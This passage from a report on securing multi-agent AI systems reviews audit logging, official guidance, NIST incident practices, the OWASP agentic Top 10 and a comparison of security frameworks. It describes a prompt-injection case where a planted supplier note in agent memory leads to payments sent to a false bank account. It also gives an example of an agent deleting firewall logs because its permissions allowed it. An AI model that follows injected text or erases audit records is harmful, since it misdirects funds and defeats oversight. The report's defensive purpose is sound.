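| Versions of models, instructions, tools and policies | Whether a replay uses the same system as the original run |

Separate logs for each agent are hard to combine after an incident, so ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a unified audit log of all exchanges between agents. They also say that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them. In one of their examples, an employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

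Agents should not be able to read the audit log either, because it would give outside text another way to reach them, as in Alhindi's accounts-payable team. The entries can contain a supplier's words even if ordinary code writes them.

Complete logs take up a lot of space and gather account numbers, prices and private messages in one place. The company can reduce both problems by storing each text once and referring to it by number elsewhere, limiting who can read the log, and setting a retention period. That period has to be long enough for investigations, since a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not trace the November email in January.

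### What current guidance asks for

The joint guidance from May 2026 is the most useful official document for a company in this position. It recommends narrow permissions, gradual deployment, attack testing, a way to return to a known good version, and regular practice of the incident response plan. It also says designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need human approval. Overall, it advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

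Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed handled sensitive data. Taken literally, the guidance would rule out an agent that pays suppliers. A company that still wants to use agents for this could limit them to reading and drafting, and leave the payment to ordinary code and an employee.

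ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but this adds little when the agents share a model or rely on the same bad note. They also say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate agent security reliably. That may be true of an agent's behaviour in general, but it is too pessimistic about a narrow property like the rule on bank accounts.

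In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include a way to stop agents quickly, regular drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems, as Marlow Print did by phone. They also include checking and strengthening containment before restarting agents.

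The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. It mainly covers agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. It classes an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the fake bank change would not meet its definition of a control incident. Its idea of recording near misses is still useful here. If the payment program blocks a payment to account 90261148, no money has moved, but the false note may still be in memory, so the company should start looking for it.

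NIST's more specific work on agents, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is a draft published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks and defences, and NIST (2026) says that it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a new index for them. The draft should help testers name attacks consistently, but it isn't a test procedure.

A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts the agency's general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI system. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for all AI.) NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. It has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, so companies can't yet use the multi-agent overlay as a checklist.

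The industry counterpart is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 as its 2026 edition. More than 100 experts and practitioners helped write it. OWASP describes it as a starting point for reducing the most critical risks. A team can use the list to check whether its tests have missed a whole kind of attack. Working through all ten risks doesn't show that the system is safe, because the team still has to trace each attack through its own agents and tools.

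*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* compared 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic security work scored highest overall, at 65.3%, while a US defence department toolkit did best on development and operation. The frameworks were weakest on the unpredictability of agents and on data leaks.

The 65.3% figure probably overstates the coverage. The paper scores each threat on a three-point scale, which appears from its averages to run from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that covered nothing would still score 33%, and 65.3% would be slightly less than halfway from no coverage to full coverage. This would explain how the paper can also report that no framework covers a majority of any category.

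The threat list is also a weak basis for choosing a framework. Generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the initial review. The scores measure how well each framework matches that list, which may leave out important threats or count similar ones several times.
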